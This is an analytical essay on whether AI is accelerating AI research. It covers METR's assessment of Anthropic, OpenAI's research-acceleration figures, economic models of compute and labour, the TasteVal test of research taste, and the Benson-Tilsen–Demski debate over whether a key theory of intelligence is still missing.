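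Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same projects in the same way. But when experiments become quick to write, researchers write more of them, including ones they would never have bothered with before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Each finding probably takes more code than it used to, so eight times the code would produce less than eight times the research.

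The effect of eight times as much code on research output depends on how well code can substitute for everything else research needs. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several standard economic models. In every one, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. In a simple version of such a model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is 60%, eight times the code gives 8^0.6, or about 3.5 times the research. If AI code is twice as wordy, the real increase in code is only fourfold, which gives about 2.3 times the research.

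AI could also speed up the remaining 40 days by helping to choose and interpret experiments. If it made that work three times faster, the 100-day project would take about 19 days, a speed-up of 5.2. But researchers spend some of those days waiting for training runs to finish. If the waiting takes 25 days, AI labour alone can't shorten the project to less than 25 days, so the speed-up can't exceed four. Buying more computers helps when experiments can run in parallel, but much less when the design of each experiment depends on the result of the last.

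### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence on the actual speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers examined the company for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5. According to Mowshowitz, the researchers saw the test scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys and how much the company spends on running agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

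Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many standard tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From this and from evidence they could not publish, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

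The finding depends heavily on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, one could still argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. That is difficult to argue once the internal models are included.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the current acceleration, and guessed "perhaps ≈80%", a figure Mowshowitz quotes from the AI Futures Project's discussion of the study. If this means 80% of the added speed, then without AI Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. METR also thought other causes mattered a great deal when the acceleration began in late 2025.

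Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of the conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

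Mother Jones reports that one sceptic of the intelligence explosion told readers the study "is missing too much", and it also reports doubts about METR's independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. These concerns don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they do mean that anyone who raises a forecast because of the 80% is trusting METR's judgement much more than its published data.

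Anthropic had come close to the same figure. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

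Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. Those who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. The numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR trial in the spring of 2025 in which 16 experienced software developers worked through 246 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the misjudgement is a good reason to discount the twelvefold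 figure.

METR gave several reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration. The index covers only tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's growth in the early years may also have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, has found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, because those models improve two to three times faster than the older kind. METR's baseline period includes months when Anthropic had no reasoning models, so some of the doubling may come from the switch to reasoning models rather than from AI doing research. The switch is unlikely to explain all of it, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and Anthropic's acceleration began a year later.

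OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile with a doubling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two weeks after METR's study, reports that the company's agents finish 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Between May and October, the agents' working time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days per calendar day. Yet OpenAI's version of the index has risen only 17% faster than the rate Epoch estimated: 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 points a year from late 2024 onwards, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

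Agent labour rose elevenfold for 17% more progress, which is roughly what a severe bottleneck would produce. OpenAI had warned in its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments. But most of the extra labour arrived after May, and a model takes months to develop, so the effect of that labour may not have reached the index yet. The two growth rates also come from different organisations and overlapping periods. OpenAI's result makes an industry-wide doubling of the pace unlikely as of late 2026, but it does not rule out a doubling at Anthropic.

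### Computing power for experiments

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have multiplied the researchers' labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who is on METR's staff but had no part in the study, works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

AI gets better partly because companies train with more computing power and partly because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield the same performance from less computation. If growth in training compute did not speed up, algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration, so it must have become more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Algorithmic progress requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, and making it two to three times faster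 with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labour.

Ten is close to the staff's own twelve, and Cotra finds the agreement striking. But the agreement depends on the assumption of equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, even doubling algorithmic progress would take ten times the labour, and tripling it would take nearly forty times. The model also puts no ceiling on the speed-up. In Amdahl's law some of the work never gets faster, whereas in this model enough labour can always make up for scarce computing power. That assumption may be reasonable for a doubling but quite wrong for a hundredfold speed-up.

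Cotra's first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If algorithms accounted for half, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for total progress to double. If they accounted for nine-tenths, it has to become only 2.1 times as fast.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) uses public data to estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations to reach this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, algorithms would account for 56% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, and their progress would have to become about 2.8 times faster to double that total, which is near the top of Cotra's range.

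Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so it matters even if algorithms account for a large share of progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its final view.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in the computing power for research caused much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power to match. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI triples the labour and the company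 triples the computing power, progress becomes three times faster, but with the extra labour alone it would be only 1.8 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the added computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under half.

For a forecast, whether the process can continue matters more than whether AI deserves credit for the extra machines, which the company may have bought because of AI. People and AI can use better software to make further improvements as fast as they can work, but adding computing power takes money and construction. An acceleration that needs both will slow down when growth in the supply of chips does.

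OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. With the weights in Greenblatt's model, agents would have to make progress about 1.3 times faster to offset the loss of people, and about 1.2 times faster to offset the loss of computing power. Both figures are close to the 17% in OpenAI's index and far from a doubling. The answers are guesses about an imaginary choice, and people may be reluctant to offer up their colleagues, but the results give little reason to think that OpenAI's researchers are working ten times as fast as before.

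### Choosing experiments

When computing power is scarce, the most valuable skill is choosing experiments that don't waste it. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research tested this part of research taste in *TasteVal* (2026). They gave eight open-ended problems to 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026. The problems were of the kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

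The model or person under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. To separate taste from coding skill, the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip, with one experiment running at a time. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

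Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much, at $282 per attempt against $9,123. The leading models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach an expert's result, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months throughout, so they have improved more slowly at going beyond an expert's result.

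In Greenblatt's model, using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much, and would make software progress about 1.5 times faster with no extra labour. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that improving taste alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

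There are good reasons to treat it as one. The problems needed only one chip and gave quick, clear scores, often within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human attempts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Nobody in the test had to choose which problem was worth working on, the part of taste that matters most to the missing-theory view.

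A model that relies on the fixed coding agent never sees its own code, so it might notice less and make worse choices. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do the coding as well. It reached 0.80 times the experts' efficiency doing both jobs and 0.84 times with the fixed agent, so dividing the work does not seem to have hurt its performance. A more capable coding agent might have raised everyone's results, but the test does not measure by how much.

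### Work that needs new ideas

Greenblatt distinguishes what AI speeds up from what it doesn't in a different way. In Redwood Research's post on very large software tasks, he considers separately how easily the AI can check its own work and how much the task depends on ideas that nobody has published. AI does best when checking is easy, so that it can proceed by trial and error, and when the task needs no new ideas.

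His own trials in early 2026 show the difference. He gave AI agents two huge software projects, each of which would take one person 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, but much of it worked. He also gave them a hard AI research problem, improving something that experts had already optimised. The results were just as easy to check, but the agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

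Greenblatt argues that most research at AI companies lies outside the easy category, because checking a result takes expensive computing time or because setting up and interpreting the experiment takes judgement. AI can build internal tools and write fast versions of precisely described experiments. If that were all it could do, he would expect a moderate speed-up and then a bottleneck somewhere else, as Amdahl's law would suggest. But he thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly unimaginative work, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed up a great deal. He thinks AI could become something like those engineers if its taste improved moderately.

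These trials, and a run of models that were better than he had expected, led him in the spring of 2026 to raise his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He counts research as fully automated when firing every human researcher would slow it by only about 5%. For a weaker milestone, where a company would be better off losing its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020, he gave a 30% chance by the same date and a median of early 2031. He warned that his guesses were unstable.

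Greenblatt wrote this before METR's study. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of two is well above that range, even after subtracting the fifth that METR attributes to other causes, though Tadepalli's accounting makes the gap much smaller. The distinction between checkable work and new ideas holds either way, because Anthropic's index measures progress on tasks that are easy to check.

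### Faster in which direction?

Benson-Tilsen could accept that AI research is going twice as fast and still keep his forecast. If AI companies are working on the wrong problem, going faster doesn't bring superhuman AI any closer. He would expect their benchmark scores to rise faster, because they are good at raising them.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that three ideas are missing, that they must be found one after another, and that the median wait for all three is 50 years at the old pace. The chance of finding them all within five years is about 0.3%. If AI doubles the pace of the research that finds such ideas, the chance is still only about 2%. At ten times the pace, it would be 50%. Someone with Benson-Tilsen's view therefore has little reason to change it because of METR's headline figure, but would have to change it a lot if Cotra's tenfold gain in labour also applied to the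 search for missing ideas and nothing else held that search back.

TasteVal offers a little evidence on whether AI is speeding up fundamental discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new they were. The stronger attempts mostly combined published methods or altered one of them. None of them contained a component that was missing from the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. But the human experts' submissions had none either, so the result is only weak evidence against a speedup. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the problems may not require it. A fairer test would run for months on problems where the known methods have stopped working.

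The results also fit Demski's argument fairly well, since he expected AI to combine published methods. To the charge of working on the wrong problem, he would reply that AI companies aren't the only ones who can have AI do the implementation, so researchers with unfashionable theories of intelligence can have them built and tested too. If the existing ideas are nearly enough, some of those neglected designs should start to produce abilities that the standard methods lack, such as learning a new subject from as little material as a person needs. If people seriously try the old ideas for several years with AI doing the implementation and no such abilities appear, Benson-Tilsen's explanation would be the better one.

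## Why do some researchers think that a key theory is still missing?

Partway through the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen could not tell which part of his reasoning Demski rejected, so he set it out in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, meaning ideas about how to learn and think that somebody could turn into a program.
2. Matter doesn't follow those ideas by default. A piece of silicon does not happen to run them, just as a pile of steel does not happen to be a bridge. So general intelligence is probably a long way off, because people can find the ideas but can't do much in a couple of years.
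3. There is no strong evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. Forecasters should therefore consider themselves fairly uninformed about the date, although what they do know points somewhat towards an earlier one.
5. Uninformed forecasters should spread their probability over a long period.

Demski accepted the first step, though he thought the ideas were much easier to find than Benson-Tilsen did. He accepted that silicon does not become intelligent by itself, but added that steel is far more likely to become a bridge once people are trying to build one. He did not accept that general intelligence must therefore be a long way off. He called this reasoning a "very loose and unreliable form of argument", since it would also have put bridges a long way off before anyone had built one. On the third step, he pointed out that he could talk to his computer as he would to a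 person. He suspected they would both count this as strong evidence if it weren't for what Benson-Tilsen calls the missing update, explained below. He gave no separate answer to the last two steps.

Demski is right that the second step doesn't support its conclusion. Steel never arranges itself into a bridge, yet people can lay a beam across a stream in an afternoon. A bridge across a strait may have to wait for better steel and better mathematics. In his closing remarks, Benson-Tilsen agreed that bridges come much sooner when people are trying to build them. But he said that anyone who expects the first bridge within a few years must know roughly what it requires and how much of that still has to be worked out. Before expecting it that soon, he would want to see a proof of concept for the core parts, and he thought Demski wavered over whether the chatbots of 2025 were one.

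The argument therefore depends mostly on the third step, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how many ideas are missing and gives equal probabilities to none, one, two, three and four. People find missing ideas one after another, taking an average of 15 years for each, and if none is missing, superhuman AI is certain to arrive within five years. The chance that it arrives within five years is then about 27%, with 20 percentage points coming from the case where nothing is missing. If the forecaster rules that case out, the chance falls to about 8%.

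In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says he believes, but not very strongly, that something is missing. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires, except that people don't seem to have enough yet.

### Bridges and blockers

People often tell Benson-Tilsen that researchers have now removed certain obstacles that AI used to face, so AGI could arrive at any time. He answers that a bridge holds weight because somebody found an arrangement of parts that carries the load to the ground, not merely because nothing is stopping it. If someone who has never designed a bridge looks at a drawing of one and sees no reason for it to fall, that is poor evidence that it would stand.

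Benson-Tilsen's essay does discuss several fields in which things tend to work unless something gets in the way. Kokotajlo had pointed out to him that farmers bred better animals for centuries without knowing how heredity worked. Benson-Tilsen replies that the animals already carried a huge number of well-tested genes, so the farmers only had to select among them. An experienced designer can likewise assume that a new product will work if it resembles earlier ones. He thinks AI researchers have nothing similar to draw on, because nobody has built a general intelligence before. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were altering and recombining detailed copies of human brains.

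One could object that they do have a store, namely everything people have written. Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was close to the heart of their disagreement. Demski's view requires that current or near-future AI designs can represent the important parts of intelligence, and that the training data is rich enough for training to find them. Benson-Tilsen doubts that the data is rich enough, because people write down their conclusions and very little of the thinking that led to them. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts and the hunches the mathematician dropped after a few seconds. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, have written about how they think, but Benson-Tilsen considers them exceptions.

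Demski conceded that writing reveals little about the inner workings of a mind. He granted that the deep structure of thought might be so alien to language models that it would take decades to capture, but he did not expect this. Reasoning models also weaken Benson-Tilsen's point, because they make their own failed attempts during training and don't need written records of other people's. This helps where somebody can check the answer, but much less with learning to judge whether a new concept is worth having, which may not become clear for years.

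Another version of the "no blockers" argument is that so many researchers are trying to build AGI that one of them will find any missing idea. Benson-Tilsen calls it an accounting mistake to use this argument to show that AGI is near, because that counts a discovery nobody has made as if it had already been made. Somebody may well find the idea, but we can't infer when from the number of people looking.

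He has a similar complaint about people who say "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning, self-play or AI that does AI research. They see no obstacle beyond X, and they tend to assume that a working example of X is nearly as good as its most powerful form. In self-play, for example, an AI improves by playing against copies of itself, which gives it an endless supply of opponents at the right level. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way. Evolution produced human intelligence partly through competition among similar creatures, which might suggest that self-play is all that AI still needs. Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers with AlphaZero are most of the way to what evolution had, because competition among animals and the play of children involve far more than two copies of a program playing a board game with fixed rules.

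In the comments under the debate, Noosphere89 argued that language models lack little besides long-term memory and continual learning. On this account, a model's weights stop changing after training, so it loses what it has worked out and can't build small insights into a large one the way people do. Benson-Tilsen replied that Noosphere89 had no reason to assume that nothing else was missing. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought this was unfair because Noosphere89 had explained how those two gaps could cause the failures that people observe.

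Bushnaq was right that this is an argument, but several different gaps could cause the same failures. Researchers can find out which gaps are responsible by giving models good memory and continual learning and seeing which failures remain.

Benson-Tilsen is equally unimpressed by the claim that deep learning is "the right paradigm". He says it rules out very little, like the claim that AGI will be a computer program, which everyone accepts. Even if every component of the first AGI ran on deep learning, most of the design could still be unknown. He also compared forecasts from rising AI performance to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become vastly more powerful, but only after people had invented several other things. Demski broadly agreed about vehicles but did not think the lesson applied to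 AI, where he believes execution matters more than method.

### What evolution had to find

Benson-Tilsen's evidence that general intelligence requires several ideas comes largely from how evolution produced it. Evolution varied brain designs in many ways at once over a very long time, with feedback from whole lives and not just short training runs. Human researchers have had a few decades, though Benson-Tilsen expects them to be much faster, perhaps a million times as fast as evolution. But a millionth of the roughly 600 million years since the first nervous systems is 600 years, so the comparison is far too rough to distinguish five years from fifty.

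Researchers might avoid the need for new ideas by having computers repeat evolution's search for intelligence. Shulman expects this to become possible with enough computing power. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but does not expect it soon. Researchers would have to design a simulated world in which intelligence could evolve, and he predicts that the first attempts would produce almost nothing. Simplifying the world would save computing power but might remove whatever made the real search succeed. Evolution also needs a great many generations, which must run one after another even if researchers add more computers.

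People disagree about how much evolution had to discover. Noosphere89 argued, following the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, that people acquire most of their abilities during their own lives. If so, evolution just had to produce a way of learning that lets people pick up physics, chess and most of common sense within a lifetime. That might take only a few ideas. Noosphere89 also expects researchers in the 2030s to have enough computing power to run many experiments at the scale of a human brain.

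Evolution's search was long, but it was also blind, and much of it shaped bodies rather than minds. Its length therefore doesn't reliably show how many ideas people still need, which considerably weakens the evolutionary argument.

### The missing update

When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people become more confident that the machine has it. Benson-Tilsen thinks they should also become less confident that the task required general intelligence. He calls this the "missing update" because people tend to leave it out.

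In the classic example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, hardly anyone thought it was generally intelligent, and people concluded instead that chess didn't require general intelligence.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the two changes of opinion. Before the test, an observer gives a machine a 5% chance of being generally intelligent and is 80% sure that the task requires general intelligence. A generally intelligent machine would certainly succeed. A machine without general intelligence succeeds half the time if the task doesn't require it, and never if it does. If the machine succeeds, the chance that it is generally intelligent rises from 5% to 34%, and the chance that the task requires general intelligence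 falls from 80% to 28%. Someone who is still 80% sure that the task requires general intelligence has to conclude that the machine is at least 80% likely to have it.

Suppose the machine also succeeds at a second such task. If the two tasks are unrelated, the chance that it has general intelligence rises to 84%, because it is unlikely to have found a separate shortcut for each. But if one shortcut works for both tasks, the second success barely raises the chance.

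Benson-Tilsen believes that language models have such a shared shortcut. AI companies optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and plentiful in the data, and these tasks cover an enormous range of what people talk about. When a person discusses category theory fluently, we can infer that they would recognise the same mathematical structure in an unfamiliar setting and could alter it and see what follows. Benson-Tilsen thinks we cannot infer this about language models, since they could have learned to produce the sentences without acquiring those abilities.

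Demski agreed that he had something to explain, because in 2016 he had expected a machine as fluent as the models of 2025 to understand much more than they did. One possibility he saw was that fluency needs less intelligence than he had thought, which is part of why he still considers a long timeline possible. The other was that his original expectation was right and the understanding will come later, much as later aeroplanes could do far more than the first ones. His version of the missing update also included a lesson that Benson-Tilsen doesn't draw. AI had improved through steady increments and larger scale more than Demski expected, so he became more sceptical that it needs once-a-century insights.

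The shortcut explanation becomes harder to defend as AI does more. By the autumn of 2026 it would have to account for the automation of mathematics. Benson-Tilsen could answer that mathematics, like chess, turned out not to require general intelligence. He may be right, but each task he concedes in this way removes a reason to think that AI without general intelligence will fall short of doing nearly everything.

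### Ideas reached and ideas copied

Benson-Tilsen's main candidate for what is missing is the ability to reach ideas "originarily", which means forming them oneself rather than taking them from someone else. In his example, a child notices that some objects are for sitting on, and only later attaches the word "chair" to that concept. Language models, he says, mostly get the concept from people's descriptions of chairs.

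An idea can be originary without being new. Billions of people have already worked out what chairs are, but a child who does so still goes through much the same process as someone making a discovery. A commenter pointed out that people rarely extend human knowledge. Society may have to raise hundreds of people to get one scientist, and perhaps a billion to get the one who advances a particular field, so the commenter thought it harsh to dismiss AI for not having made great discoveries yet. Benson-Tilsen answered that nearly every child has the ability he means, though people differ in how far they take it. He doubts that any AI design of 2025 has it at all.

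Demski thought that the models were already a little creative and would become more so. He also worried that critics were making a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, named after the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. A critic can always define creativity as whatever AI still can't do, and any innovation looks obvious in hindsight. Read literally, "creating new knowledge" even includes a calculator multiplying two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Demski noted that Wyeth, who was arguing the sceptical side, had accepted one example of innovation by a language model as genuine, though not very exciting.

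The missing update can look the same as moving the goalposts, because in both cases the critic sees AI pass a test and then says the test wasn't a good one. Knowing what the critic predicted beforehand helps to tell them apart. Benson-Tilsen predicted, among other things, that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as the ones mathematicians devise, and wouldn't match their current performance with 300 times less training data.

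He later said that he should perhaps have written 1,000 or 3,000 times less, which makes the prediction safer. He meant that no model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by 40 would match the leading models. If one did, he would be confused and would shorten his timeline somewhat, but data efficiency is a secondary issue for him. He would shorten it much more if AI created interesting concepts of its own.

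He is also wary of benchmarks, because their tasks tend to be short and similar to one another, with clear criteria for success. The worry is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, because the evidence he would accept takes the longest to collect and people argue about it most.

### What other researchers think is missing

Benson-Tilsen does not name the missing ideas, and says that people haven't grasped "even the basic thing we are trying to refer to". Other researchers who doubt that language models are enough are more specific.

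Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on deep learning. He has long argued that language models lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine acted differently. He thinks text contains too little about the physical world for a machine to learn such a model from reading. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of what comes next, rather than every pixel. They could then plan by trying out actions inside the model.

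A commenter on the debate made the related suggestion that AI that generates moving three-dimensional scenes could supply something like the human ability to picture past and possible events, and that this might be one of the last few missing pieces. Benson-Tilsen found this implausible. He thinks people can picture events because they are generally intelligent, so adding a scene generator would be like hand-coding a vision system's filters when the system could learn them. This objection applies less to LeCun, who wants the machine to learn its world model.

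François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that has practised on millions of similar problems may be extremely skilled but not very intelligent. Chollet thinks AI needs a way to construct solutions to unfamiliar problems from very few examples, and has proposed combining deep learning with a search through possible programs.

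Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, also belongs to this group, though people often quote him in favour of scaling. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods which can use growing amounts of computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge about a task. Benson-Tilsen says in his earlier essay that this doesn't make computing power all that matters, as some people conclude, because somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton doesn't draw that conclusion either. In 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate people, whereas an intelligent system should have goals and learn from the results of its own actions.

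Patel himself argued in 2025 that the inability to learn on the job was a major obstacle. A new employee becomes useful by picking up context and correcting mistakes over months, while a language model starts afresh in each session. His forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is therefore a big change, and Mowshowitz lists him among those who revised their forecasts after METR's study.

Demis Hassabis likewise expects AGI by about 2030, although he thinks "one or two" breakthroughs are still missing. These would have to fill quite a long list of gaps, which in January 2026 included learning from just a few examples and better planning (Fortune, 2026). His definition of AGI requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and the ability to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them.

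Byrnes thinks the missing piece is the human brain's learning method. In his account, much of the brain starts out knowing almost nothing and learns a model of the world throughout life, while older parts supply the basic drives that determine what it aims for. He expects someone to reproduce this method eventually, and thinks it would need far less data and computing power than language models do. If he is right, researchers could go a long time without visible progress towards superhuman AI and then get there very quickly.

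Demski read Thane Ruthenis's pessimistic case about language models shortly before cutting his estimate to 30%. Ruthenis describes the models as sleepwalking. He thinks they respond to a blend of similar problems from their training rather than to the problem in front of them, and that this is why they can do advanced work and then fail a slightly altered riddle. He gave about an 80% chance that they will never become generally intelligent or even automate the research that improves them.

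Ruthenis did expect language models to automate formal mathematics, because they can draw on far more known results and tricks at once than a person can. The mathematical successes of 2026 therefore don't contradict his view, as they do that of many sceptics. He also allowed that language models might greatly speed up research while people stayed in charge, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic. His prediction would fail if AI did that research without people.

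Even so, Ruthenis's timeline is much shorter than Benson-Tilsen's. He thinks few pieces are missing, and finds it implausible that people would need ten years to find a better method. The date depends more on how many ideas are missing, and how hard they are, than on whether any are missing. In the invented example above, the chance of superhuman AI within five years is 28% if one idea is missing and about 0.5% if three are. LeCun, Chollet and Sutton each emphasise one main deficiency and have a programme for fixing it. Benson-Tilsen would call all of these positions "we just need X".

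Mother Jones reports that some other observers once sceptical of warnings about superintelligence have partly changed their minds, and it names METR's study as the most influential new evidence. However, faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence that no key idea is missing.

### What surveys of researchers found

The best-known survey on this question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. From summer 2024 to spring 2025, 24 experienced researchers, led by the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, worked on 17 topics and also surveyed the wider AAAI community (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce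 AGI. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

The result was consistent with other reporting at the time. In the month the report came out, Fortune (2025) wrote that many researchers regarded the predictions of AI company leaders as marketing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, had said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026".

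But the survey question behind the 76% was only about scaling, though people often quote the figure as support for the missing-theory view. Demski, who had little faith in scaling alone, might well have answered "unlikely" too. The years before the survey show how different doubting scaling is from thinking that a theory is missing. John D. Cook recalls in *AGI, ASI, A*I* that around the release of GPT-4 some people felt that AI needed something more. They were right in that much of the later progress came from reasoning models and tool use, not just larger models. But the first reasoning models came out only 18 months after GPT-4, and they did not require a new theory of intelligence.

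Some of the criticisms that researchers made in 2025 also look outdated. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi said that AI still struggled with "fundamental reasoning tasks", a claim that is hard to defend for the models of late 2026. The panel also complained that AI couldn't learn continuously and lacked a proper memory for events, which is closer to the deficiencies Hassabis was still naming a year later.

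A poll from October 2026 asked about breakthroughs directly. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, gives the results:

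| Does AGI require a fundamental breakthrough? | Share of the 103 |
|---|---|
| Yes, it does | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

Even if the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, there were so few that the 52.4% could be off by nearly ten percentage points in either direction by chance. The sample probably wasn't random, since about 44% of respondents were in Europe and only 21% in North America, where most of the leading AI companies are. The poll also can't show whether opinion has shifted since the AAAI survey, because its question and respondents were different.

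Most of the same respondents expected AGI soon or thought it already existed. Playtech reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, which adds up to 66%. Since 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, the two groups must overlap. If nobody who thought AGI already existed also said it required a breakthrough, then at least 19 of the 103 respondents expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years.

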